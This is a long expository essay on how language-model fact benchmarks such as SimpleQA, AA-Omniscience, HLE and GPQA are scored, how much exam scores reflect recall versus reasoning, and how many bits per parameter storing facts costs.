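SimpleQA's F-score combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model got right, c / (c + i). It is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one, and it simplifies to

F = 2c / (N + c + i)

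AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis now calls the result the net score:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The score runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer the same 400 of 1,000 questions without guessing. Their guesses on the other 600 are right 10% of the time. The cautious model guesses on 100 of those 600 and abstains on the rest. The bold model guesses on all 600.

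| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 + 10 = 410 | 400 + 60 = 460 |
| Incorrect | 90 | 540 |
| Abstained | 500 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 41% | 46% |
| F-score | 54.7% | 46% |
| Net score | 32 | −8 |
| Hallucination rate | 15% | 100% |

The models know equally much, but the bold one is five points ahead on accuracy and far behind on the other measures.

The scores differ in how sure a model should be before it answers. Under accuracy, a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. Under the net score, a guess with a probability p of being right gains p points and loses 1 − p on average, so it raises the score only if p is more than one half. The F-score lies in between, and still rewards many guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. One more guess adds 2p, on average, to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises F only if 2p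 is greater than F. A model with an F-score of 55% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 27.5% chance of being right, and a model with an F-score of 20% gains from any guess with more than a 10% chance.

Results for real models show the same effects. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%). But GPT-5 abstained on 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for o3, and had the higher F-score (59.7% to 57.6%). GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast had almost equal accuracy, at 16.0% and 15.7%, but GPT-5 mini was right about half the time when it attempted an answer, and Grok 4 Fast only 18% of the time.

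A net score also has weaknesses. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. They suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for each wrong answer, so that guessing would raise the expected score whenever the chance of being right was above one in three. A model can get a good hallucination rate even more easily by declining to answer. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. It presumably knew very few of the answers and declined nearly all the other questions.

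Mixing knowledge with caution in one score also complicates comparisons with reasoning ability. Jackson and colleagues found that a model's general ability did not reliably predict its net score. Their examples include gpt-oss-120b, which did well on a broad set of capability benchmarks but badly on AA-Omniscience because it guessed so much. A model can know a good deal and still have a low net score, so this result does not show that ability and stored knowledge are unrelated. Accuracy is the better measure for studying that relationship, even though a model can gain a few points by guessing.

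### How accuracy scores encourage guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) puts this incentive at the centre of its explanation of hallucination. As Jackson and colleagues summarize it, most benchmarks score a model higher for guessing than for admitting that it doesn't know. Developers who tune their models to do well on these benchmarks therefore reinforce overconfidence, and hallucinations persist even as models improve. The remedy is to change how benchmarks treat abstention, and AA-Omniscience is one attempt.

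Accuracy scoring rewards guessing, because a guess may score points and abstaining scores none. It is less certain how much of the hallucination in real models comes from this incentive. The small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained also became overconfident, though no benchmark had influenced them. Scoring therefore better explains why developers have not trained this tendency away than how it starts.

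A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. OpenAI tested this by asking models to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers. Models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their stated confidence was consistently too high. A second method, asking a model the same question 100 times and counting how often each answer came up, worked better. For o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its chance of being correct. So at least some models contain usable information about their own uncertainty, even if their stated confidence is inaccurate.

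A model that answers more questions correctly may not improve its net score if it also guesses more often. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a record accuracy of 67.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not get right gives 23.8% wrong answers for Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Fable 5. Right and wrong answers therefore both rose by 1.8 percentage points, and both models had a net score of 43.4.

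### The best scores in late 2026

Which model ranks first now depends on the score used. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led on the net score with 54, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Readers can calculate the missing figures for the two leaders from the formulas.

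| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Incorrect | about 22% | about 5% |
| Abstained or only partly correct | about 10% | about 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 produced more correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon gave false answers about a fifth as often. These figures don't measure how many more facts Fable 5.1 can recall, because some of its extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, and Carbon may have abstained on questions it could have answered.

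The top accuracy on the original 6,000 questions was 39% in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro then reached 54%, as VentureBeat reported, and Fable 5.1 reached 67.2% by September 2026. The strongest models on this test do not fit Van der Giessen's suspicion that developers are giving up knowledge to improve reasoning, but some others may. On FACTS Parametric, where Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4% in December 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 43.2%, more than 12 points below the earlier GPT-5.

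### What the rankings pay for

Few customers choose a model by its score on a single fact test. They are more likely to notice a composite ranking, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so the weight a ranking gives to fact tests is a rough measure of what a developer gains by storing more facts in a model. According to Haas and colleagues, SimpleQA became an industry standard within a year of its release, and both OpenAI and Google have published fact tests.

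The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks, most of which test long tasks in office work, coding and science. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. In version 4, according to VentureBeat, each counted for 6.25%, so the index now gives more weight to recall and slightly less to avoiding false answers.

The index rewards developers for improving fact recall, but this is far from its main incentive. A developer that raises its model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience by ten percentage points gains one point on the index from that component. Ten points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, also add one point, and ten on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, add one and a half. If storing facts took capacity away from coding, point for point, the index would give developers a reason to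 favour coding.

Because of how the index counts the two parts of AA-Omniscience, a model can gain points by learning an answer it used to get wrong but lose points by learning one on which it used to abstain. Consider a model that gets 67 out of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 9, which is close to Fable 5.1's record. Its hallucination rate is 24/33, or 72.7%. If it learns the answer to a question it used to get wrong, its accuracy rises, its hallucination rate falls, and it gains about 0.14 points on the index. If it instead learns the answer to a question on which it used to abstain, its accuracy rises by the same amount, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 24/32, or 75%, because the same number of wrong answers is divided by fewer missed questions. The two effects nearly cancel, and the model ends up about 0.01 points worse off.

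Other rankings give facts more weight. FACTS Parametric makes up a quarter of the overall score in Google's suite, which covers only factual accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular kinds of work. Business knowledge, as measured by AA-Omniscience, makes up 30% of its strategy and operations index, according to its *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*. A developer that wants to sell to consultants has more reason to build business facts into its model than one that sells to programmers.

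HLE-Diamond, which makes up another 10% of the Intelligence Index, also tests stored facts. It is a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions that models answer without tools. Its designers class half of them as knowledge questions and half as reasoning questions. If that division is right, recall accounts for roughly 15% of the index, one and a half times the weight of AA-Omniscience accuracy alone.

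## How much of an academic exam score is recall

A question on an academic exam may require a model to remember a fact, work something out, or do both. The total score doesn't show how much of the result came from recall and how much from reasoning, though people often read it as a measure of the model's intelligence.

### What the questions demand

MMLU's 15,908 multiple-choice questions vary widely in how much a model has to remember. The one about daps, yaps and baps supplies nearly everything the model needs. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) analyses a question at the other extreme, which tests the definition of a logical fallacy called *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, the mistake of believing a claim because nobody has disproved it. One of the options is "Appeal to ignorance", so a model that knows the term can answer without working anything out.

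Lucky guesses also raise the score. If a model knows half the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, it scores 62.5% on average when each question has four options, as in MMLU. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that MMLU-Pro, a harder version, has ten options per question to make guessing less useful. The same model would average 55% there.

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question, from a group of benchmarks that includes MMLU-Pro, about why genetic drift matters less in human evolution now than it did 20,000 years ago. Genetic drift is random change in how common different genes are, and it has the most effect in small populations. A model can work out the answer in one step from that fact and the fact that there are far more people today. It could also recall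 the explanation from a textbook, and its answer would look the same.

Experts in biology, chemistry and physics wrote GPQA's questions to be difficult for outsiders even with internet access. Developers usually report results on its Diamond subset, whose 198 questions include 93 on chemistry, 86 on physics and only 19 on biology, according to *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026). One published GPQA question asks why an embryo would die if someone injected sperm from one species into an egg from another species with the same number of chromosomes. The answer is harmful interactions between the two species' genes. Another tempting answer is that proteins on the egg's surface don't bind foreign sperm, but the injection bypasses the surface. Failed meiosis is also tempting, but a hybrid needs meiosis only later, to make its own sperm or eggs.

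These facts are all in genetics textbooks, so a model has probably read them many times. The hard part is seeing which ones apply. Karpathy's "basic curriculum" would presumably include such facts. A model could do well on this question without knowing anything as obscure as the year Motavita was founded.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* describes its purpose as testing the limits of AI reasoning, and some of its 2,500 questions do require reasoning. In one, a block can slide without friction along a rail. A rod connects it to an object of the same weight, W, which is initially balanced directly above the block and then topples over. The solver must find how the tension in the rod differs between when the rod is horizontal and when the object hangs straight down.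 This requires only conservation of energy, conservation of momentum and Newton's second law, but the solver has to apply them in the right order. When the rod is horizontal, conservation of momentum implies that the block is momentarily at rest. Conservation of energy then gives the object's speed, and Newton's second law gives a tension of W. The same method gives 9W at the bottom.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) prints another question, which asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Answering it requires a single anatomical fact that very few documents are likely to contain. A model that hasn't stored this fact is in much the same position as one that hasn't stored Motavita's founding year.

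Leaving obscure facts out of a model should therefore lower its GPQA score only a little and its HLE score more. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces a table from 1 May 2026 in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 46.4%. Developers have since released several stronger models, so that figure is out of date.

### Sorting exam questions into recall and reasoning

Thapa and colleagues tried to measure how much medical benchmarks test recall and how much they test reasoning. They trained a small language model on MedXpertQA, whose questions experts had already labelled as testing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. They then used the model to classify the questions in eleven benchmarks, including parts of GPQA and HLE. It classified only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy.

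The labels are rough. On 100 questions held out from training, the classifier agreed with the original labels 81% of the time, and a medical expert agreed with them 79% of the time. A formula that used only the number of words in a question matched them 72% of the time, so the labels partly track length. The classifier also put the genetic drift question in the knowledge group, although a model can work out the answer.

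One knowledge-heavy question is which element causes "blind staggers" in livestock (selenium). One reasoning-heavy question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are small. The likely cause is an organophosphate pesticide on the tractor, and the treatment is a drug that blocks the receptors the poison overstimulates. Answering correctly requires knowing that farm machinery may carry such pesticides, what symptoms they cause and which drugs counter them. It also requires connecting these facts, because the question never mentions poison.

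The models that Thapa and colleagues tested all did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions. These are scores from 2025, in per cent:

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0 | 68.9 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 58.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7 | 58.9 | 13.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.2 | 53.6 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4 | 36.0 | 12.4 |

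Thapa and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models reason less well than they remember, but a gap of this size could arise even if the models reasoned perfectly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of knowing any given medical fact. It will correctly answer 90% of the questions that need one fact. If its chance of knowing each fact is independent of the others, it will know all the facts for only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the questions that need three.

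The models also rank in almost the same order on both kinds of question. Only GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B swap places, and the differences between them are tiny. We can't tell from the sorting alone why the rankings are so similar.

Another result casts doubt on how well the labels separate recall from reasoning. When Thapa and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B to think step by step, its score rose by 8.5 points on the knowledge-heavy questions and by 4.7 points on the reasoning-heavy ones. If the knowledge-heavy questions tested only whether a model had stored a fact, one would expect the reasoning-heavy questions to show the larger gain. Either many of the knowledge-heavy questions involve some reasoning, or writing out steps helps a model recall what it has stored.

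Other researchers have used a general-purpose language model to sort the questions. For *MediQAl* (2025), a set of French medical questions, the prompt instructs the model to label each question "Understanding" or "Reasoning" without explanation. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) describes a split of MMLU-Pro in which GPT-4o gave each question a reasoning score and the researchers divided the questions at 0.5. A two-way label doesn't show that a question like the one about the mechanic needs both recall and reasoning.

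*Knowledge or Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem by examining the steps that models write out before they answer. It measures separately how accurate the facts in those steps are and how much the steps narrow down the answer. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, factual accuracy had a correlation of 0.897 with the accuracy of the final answers, and it was the better of the two predictors on most of the other medical benchmarks too. This result is consistent with Thapa and colleagues' view that medical tests depend mainly on knowledge, and was reached without using their labels.

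If models that do well on SimpleQA also do well on an academic exam, such as a medical one, part of the reason may be that both tests reward recall. Comparing SimpleQA scores with mathematics or coding scores is a better way to test whether recall is linked to reasoning.

### When nobody can check the answer

The more obscure a question is, the fewer people can tell whether its official answer is right. FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions using AI analysis and human review. It concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its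 accuracy.

One HLE question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists first made that year, rather than the obvious answer, radon, which is the rarest in nature. A model has to recall the date and infer that a few atoms amount to less than all the radon on Earth. Yet each atom of oganesson lasted about a thousandth of a second, and chemists predict that the element would be a solid at room temperature. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, by the forum user Metacelsus, cites the question as evidence that the writers aimed for "gotchas" instead of depth.

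FutureHouse blamed the errors on how the organizers built the exam. The organizers accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and this kind of filter raises the share of faulty questions, as it does in the fact benchmarks. The error rate can therefore be high even if the question writers weren't especially careless.

In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues replied that their own reviewers disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the public exam and about 18% of those in chemistry, biology and health. For the 18% figure, an answer counted as wrong only if a majority of reviewers disagreed with it. If one reviewer's disagreement were enough, the figure would be 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Phan and colleagues also pointed out that some answers come from contributors' hands-on research and may not appear in the literature. The organizers have since launched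 HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections and new questions.

The point about hands-on research is a reasonable defence of the answers, but it makes the score harder to interpret. If no document contains a fact, a model can't have learned it in training, so it has to infer the answer from related knowledge or guess.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba then reviewed the whole exam. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689, in some cases because experts disagreed or because a decision needed outside references. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version than on the original. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or the official answer had been wrong.

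AI models also helped to find errors and propose corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the models' suggestions influenced them, the corrected answers may be biased towards those that models tend to give. The corrections covered only fields where experts can establish the right answer, such as mathematics and physics, and questions in other fields were more likely to end up among the 689. Correcting an exam this way can therefore reduce its share of questions about obscure facts.

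### An encyclopedia written from memory

Exams cover only what their writers thought to ask. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) let models choose the subjects themselves. In the main experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote an encyclopedia article from memory about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles about the people and things it linked to, and so on until it had produced about a million articles.

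In a random sample of 1,000 articles, 567 were about subjects that Wikipedia also covers. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each of these articles and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page. On average, it classified 68.4% of an article's claims as true, 1.2% as false and 30.5% as impossible to verify.

Saeed and Razniewski stress that 68.4% is more than 21 points below GPT-5 mini's MMLU score, and they conclude that benchmarks overstate how reliable models are in longer texts. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a claim missing from Wikipedia may still be true. The real share of true claims could be anywhere from 68.4% to nearly 99%, a range that includes the MMLU score of about 90%. MMLU scores also reflect lucky guesses and the ability to solve problems like the one about daps and yaps, neither of which helps a model write accurately about Vannevar Bush.

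The checker could confirm 94% of claims in articles one link away from Bush, but only 56% in articles six links away. False claims stayed at 2% or below throughout. Wikipedia had pages for only about half of the most distant subjects, and those pages may well be shorter, so at least part of the decline probably reflects gaps in Wikipedia rather than in the model.

GPT-5 mini did far worse on FACTS Parametric, where it answered 16% of the questions correctly and about half the answers it gave were wrong. In its encyclopedia articles, it was wrong only about 3% of the time where Wikipedia could confirm or contradict it. Much of this difference probably arises because a model writing an article can leave out whatever it doesn't know, while Google's researchers deliberately kept questions that models had failed. Neither result is a good estimate of how much GPT-5 mini knows overall.

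### Tests that need little specialist knowledge

Some tests avoid specialist knowledge as far as possible. SimpleBench has just over 200 multiple-choice questions about physical and social situations and misleading wording. In one of its public examples, someone puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg is frying. The question asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The right answer is zero, because ice melts in a hot pan. Every model has stored that fact, so a failure has another cause. For example, a model may treat the question like an ordinary school problem and use the numbers to set up an equation, which gives 11 cubes for the last batch.

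Nine people without specialist training averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, and Anthropic's Claude Fable has scored 81.9%. The benchmark's site has crossed out its earlier claim that people outperformed every model it had tested. With so few participants, a gap of 1.8 points, or about four questions, means little. Besides reasoning, the test measures how easily irrelevant details distract a model.

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. However, the score also depends on how much computation the model uses. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of one set of puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about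 172 times as much computation.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test whose name plays on HLE's. It has 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four similar tasks. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four correctly in every repeated attempt.

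The five best models answer 96% to 98% of the individual prompts correctly on a single attempt, but their scores range from 80.5% to 92.4% under the strictest scoring. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time and made its mistakes at random, it would answer correctly on all four attempts at each of four tasks only about 61% of the time. The top models do much better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain groups of tasks that they repeatedly get wrong.

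Like the designers of the fact benchmarks, Kelly and colleagues kept only starting tasks that at least one of five leading models had got wrong in four attempts, so the score doesn't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The score also depends heavily on visual perception, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. A model that can do the subtraction may still give a wrong answer because it miscounts the steaming mugs.

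## What it costs a model to store a fact

The argument against storing obscure facts rests on the premise that they take up capacity a model could use for reasoning. Several groups have measured how much information a model can hold per parameter, and we can use their figures to estimate how much of a model a set of facts would fill.

### Counting a fact in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who knows only that a Colombian town was founded in one of 379 years can find the year by asking whether it falls in the earlier half of the range, then repeatedly halving what is left. This takes up to nine questions, because eight can distinguish only 256 years and nine can distinguish 512. Learning the year provides log₂ 379, or about 8.6, bits of information.

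Knowing the plausible range of dates saves little storage. If a model had no idea when Colombian towns were founded and considered each of the last 2,000 years equally likely, it would need about 11 bits to store each town's founding year. Knowing the range removes only 2.4 of these. A model can store the range once and use it for every town, but it must store the remaining 8.6 bits separately for each one. The kind of broad knowledge van der Giessen wants models to keep therefore takes much less storage than the details it covers.

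A model can also store part of a fact. If it gives the correct year a probability of p, it lacks log₂(1/p) bits. For example, a model that gives 1816 a probability of one in ten lacks 3.3 bits, so it has stored about 5.2 of the 8.6 bits. Researchers can read these probabilities directly and add up the stored bits over millions of facts.

### How many bits a parameter holds

The best-known measurement comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which trained models on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, choosing at random from lists of known length. Together these attributes contain 47.6 bits per person, including 16 for the birth date and one for the gender. The program also drew names from 160 million possibilities, so with a million people in the data, each name adds about 7.3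 bits.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one presentation of a fact, usually in new wording, so a single pass through a large body of text can expose a model to a famous fact many thousands of times. The models could also use most of what they had stored, because after further training on questions and answers about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

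Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. The sequences had no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Each token contains 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704. As the researchers added sequences, the total that a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

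Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mainly from a commercial table of 10 million companies with fields such as founding date and longitude. They measured capacity in facts instead of bits, as the largest number of facts for which a model gave at least 95% of the answers exactly. Capacity grew in proportion to model size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, up to about 1,000. With fewer than 35 passes, the models memorized almost nothing accurately. From similar experiments on Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts, they estimated that a model would need 100 passes and a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, to memorize all of it.

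### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits seems to come from what the researchers count. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) applied both methods to the same models, trained on invented biographies. For models with ordinary 16-bit parameters, the method of Morris and colleagues gave 1.55 to 2.13 times as many bits as Allen-Zhu and Li's. The two published figures differ by a factor of 1.8, well within this range. Allen-Zhu and Li count only what a model has learned about names and attributes, while Morris and colleagues also count anything else it has memorized about the people in its training data, so the 2-bit figure is the better one for founding years.

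The result also depends on the type of model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' procedure to a different family of small models and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter.

The Wikidata estimate is harder to compare. If a parameter holds 1 bit after 100 exposures, 67 parameters hold 67 bits, many more than a founding year needs. Some Wikidata entries, such as names and long identification numbers, contain more information than a year. But Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that Lu and colleagues also trained their models too briefly and adjusted too few of the training settings, so their estimate of a trillion parameters may be too high.

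Basareh and colleagues trained models for up to 40,000 exposures and searched for the smallest one that could memorize every fact in a set. Counting every parameter, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets. This is close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li found with one-fortieth as many exposures, at least at this small scale. They also report that the width of the model, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each word, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, each person or thing in their data had its own row of parameters in a table, so the table grew along with the data. For the largest set, of 49,920 facts, the table made up 99% of the model.

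*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses fact questions to estimate models' undisclosed sizes, summarizes earlier work as giving a range of 2 to 4 bits. Two bits is a reasonable, slightly cautious estimate for a fact that a model has seen many times.

### A million founding years

Suppose a model stores the founding years of a million towns at 9 bits each. At 2 bits per parameter, those 9 million bits take up 4.5 million parameters. This is 0.45% of a model with a billion parameters and 0.00045% of one with a trillion.

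The sum leaves out the towns' names, which the model must store to attach the years to them. At 7.3 bits per name, as in the example with a million invented people, each town takes 16.3 bits instead of 9. The sum also assumes 1,000 exposures, and texts seldom mention a small town's founding year that often. With 100 exposures, a model stores 1 bit per parameter, so the million towns need 16.3 million parameters. A model that could also name the towns founded in 1816 might need still more, because Lu and colleagues found that models stored "this company's representative is that person" and "that person represents this company" as if they were unrelated facts.

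The largest omission is the number of other facts that are just as obscure. Wikidata alone has 15,000 times as many facts as the example.

| Facts stored | Parameters needed | Compared with a billion-parameter model | Compared with a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million founding years, 2 bits per parameter | 4.5 million | 0.45% | 0.00045% |
| The same years with town names, 1 bit per parameter | 16.3 million | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
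| 15 billion facts of 9 bits each, 2 bits per parameter | 67.5 billion | 68 times its size | 6.8% |
| All of Wikidata, as Lu and colleagues estimate | 1 trillion | 1,000 times its size | 100% |

Storing facts takes up some of a model's capacity, but in a trillion-parameter model the amount is unimportant until the facts number in the billions. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Removing a million facts such as founding years from a model more than a hundred times larger would free almost no capacity.

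The premise matters much more for a cognitive core with a billion parameters. Such a model can hold about 2 billion bits even under good training conditions, so around 120 million facts the size of a founding year and a town name would fill it. A developer has to leave out most of Wikidata. Counting bits shows only how much room there is, so training experiments are needed to test whether the parameters this frees would make the model reason better.

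A benchmark's own answers take up little space in a model. At a generous 20 bits each, all 4,326 answers in SimpleQA would fit into about 43,000 parameters. But a developer who wants a high score without training on the test doesn't know which facts will come up, so the model has to store a large share of the pool the questions come from.

These figures also help show how rarely a fact must come up before looking it up takes less computation than storing it. Storing a founding year adds 4.5 parameters to the computation for each word, while reading a search result uses all the model's parameters for each word. If the search result is about as long as the rest of the query and answer, a lookup takes about 220 million times as much computation as carrying the fact through one query in a billion-parameter model, and 220 billion times as much in a trillion-parameter model. Storing a fact that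 comes up in one query in ten million, like the name of the harmonica player in the earlier example, therefore takes less computation than looking it up, even in the smaller model.

Training on a fact also takes computation, but only once. A hundred exposures of 20 tokens each make 2,000 tokens, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the total is about the same as six lookups of 1,000 tokens each. If thousands of people ask about the fact every year, avoiding those lookups quickly saves more computation than the training used, but it never does if nobody asks. For a company that answers billions of queries, the computation required is thus a weak reason to leave out moderately obscure facts.

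### Which facts a model keeps

Developers rarely choose the individual facts a model stores. Training selects most of them, favouring facts that often help to predict the text. Storing a fact that appears twice as often reduces the total prediction error by about twice as much for the same number of bits, so storing the most frequent facts first minimises error when capacity is limited. According to *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), this can produce sudden changes, because a small shift in the mixture of training data can alter which source gives the largest improvement per unit of capacity. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a threshold frequency for learning a fact, which follows a power law in model size.

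This weakens the first premise for small models too. When capacity is scarce, training tends to leave out the most obscure facts without the developer having to intervene. But training favors facts that help predict text, which may not be the best use of capacity in a model meant for reasoning.

Obscure facts in training text can keep a model from storing other facts, even when it doesn't store the obscure ones. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven eighths of the training text from a pool of biographies of 100 million additional people, most of whom never appeared. The models learned almost nothing about these people, and they also stored about 20 times less about the people they were supposed to learn, who each had 100 exposures. When the extra text instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no damage. Marking the useful biographies with a special token cut the reduction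 from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The experiment supports filtering or labelling text full of one-off facts, though it measured damage to the storage of other facts, not to reasoning.

Rare facts may also need fewer repetitions than these experiments suggest. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), models learned rarer sequences later in training but needed fewer presentations to learn them. For 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations. In larger models, the pattern extended to rarer sequences.

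Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, examined how size and frequency work together in released models. They asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, from energy, with 8.6 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service searched for each one and compared details such as the title, authors and year with the real publication, and another model judged whether the reference was relevant. For the 16 models that use all their parameters for every word and whose size was known, the average score followed

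quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a score of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.35 for one with 70 billion and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. Making a model ten times larger raises the score as much as choosing a topic with about 1,650 times as many works.

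The smallest models mostly repeat a few familiar elements. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of all, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same 1971 book with different years. Larger models recall more obscure papers. Among the real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled, the median number of citations was 2,419 for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Mixture-of-experts models fitted the trend reasonably well when the researchers counted all their parameters, not just those in use. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose mixture-of-experts models used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much per parameter.

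The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores, and the scores of models of the same size differed by up to 0.23. It is also uncertain what S measures. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training text, so they used the number of works on a topic to estimate how often the text mentions it. But that number also determines how many correct answers exist. A model asked about rural school dropout has to find ten papers among 32, while one asked about energy can pick the most famous among millions. Some of the advantage of popular topics could therefore come from having more papers to choose from. The citation counts are better evidence for the role of frequency, because they come from a comparison of papers that models recalled.

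The study covers only references in English, which have a standard format and may be unusually common in training data. One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four compared its results with human reviewers' judgments. The reviewers agreed with the service in 94.4% of cases and found no fake reference that it had accepted as real.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues calculate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on school dropout, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the sizes of the models used to fit the curve, but they suggest that making models larger is an inefficient way to cover the rarest facts.

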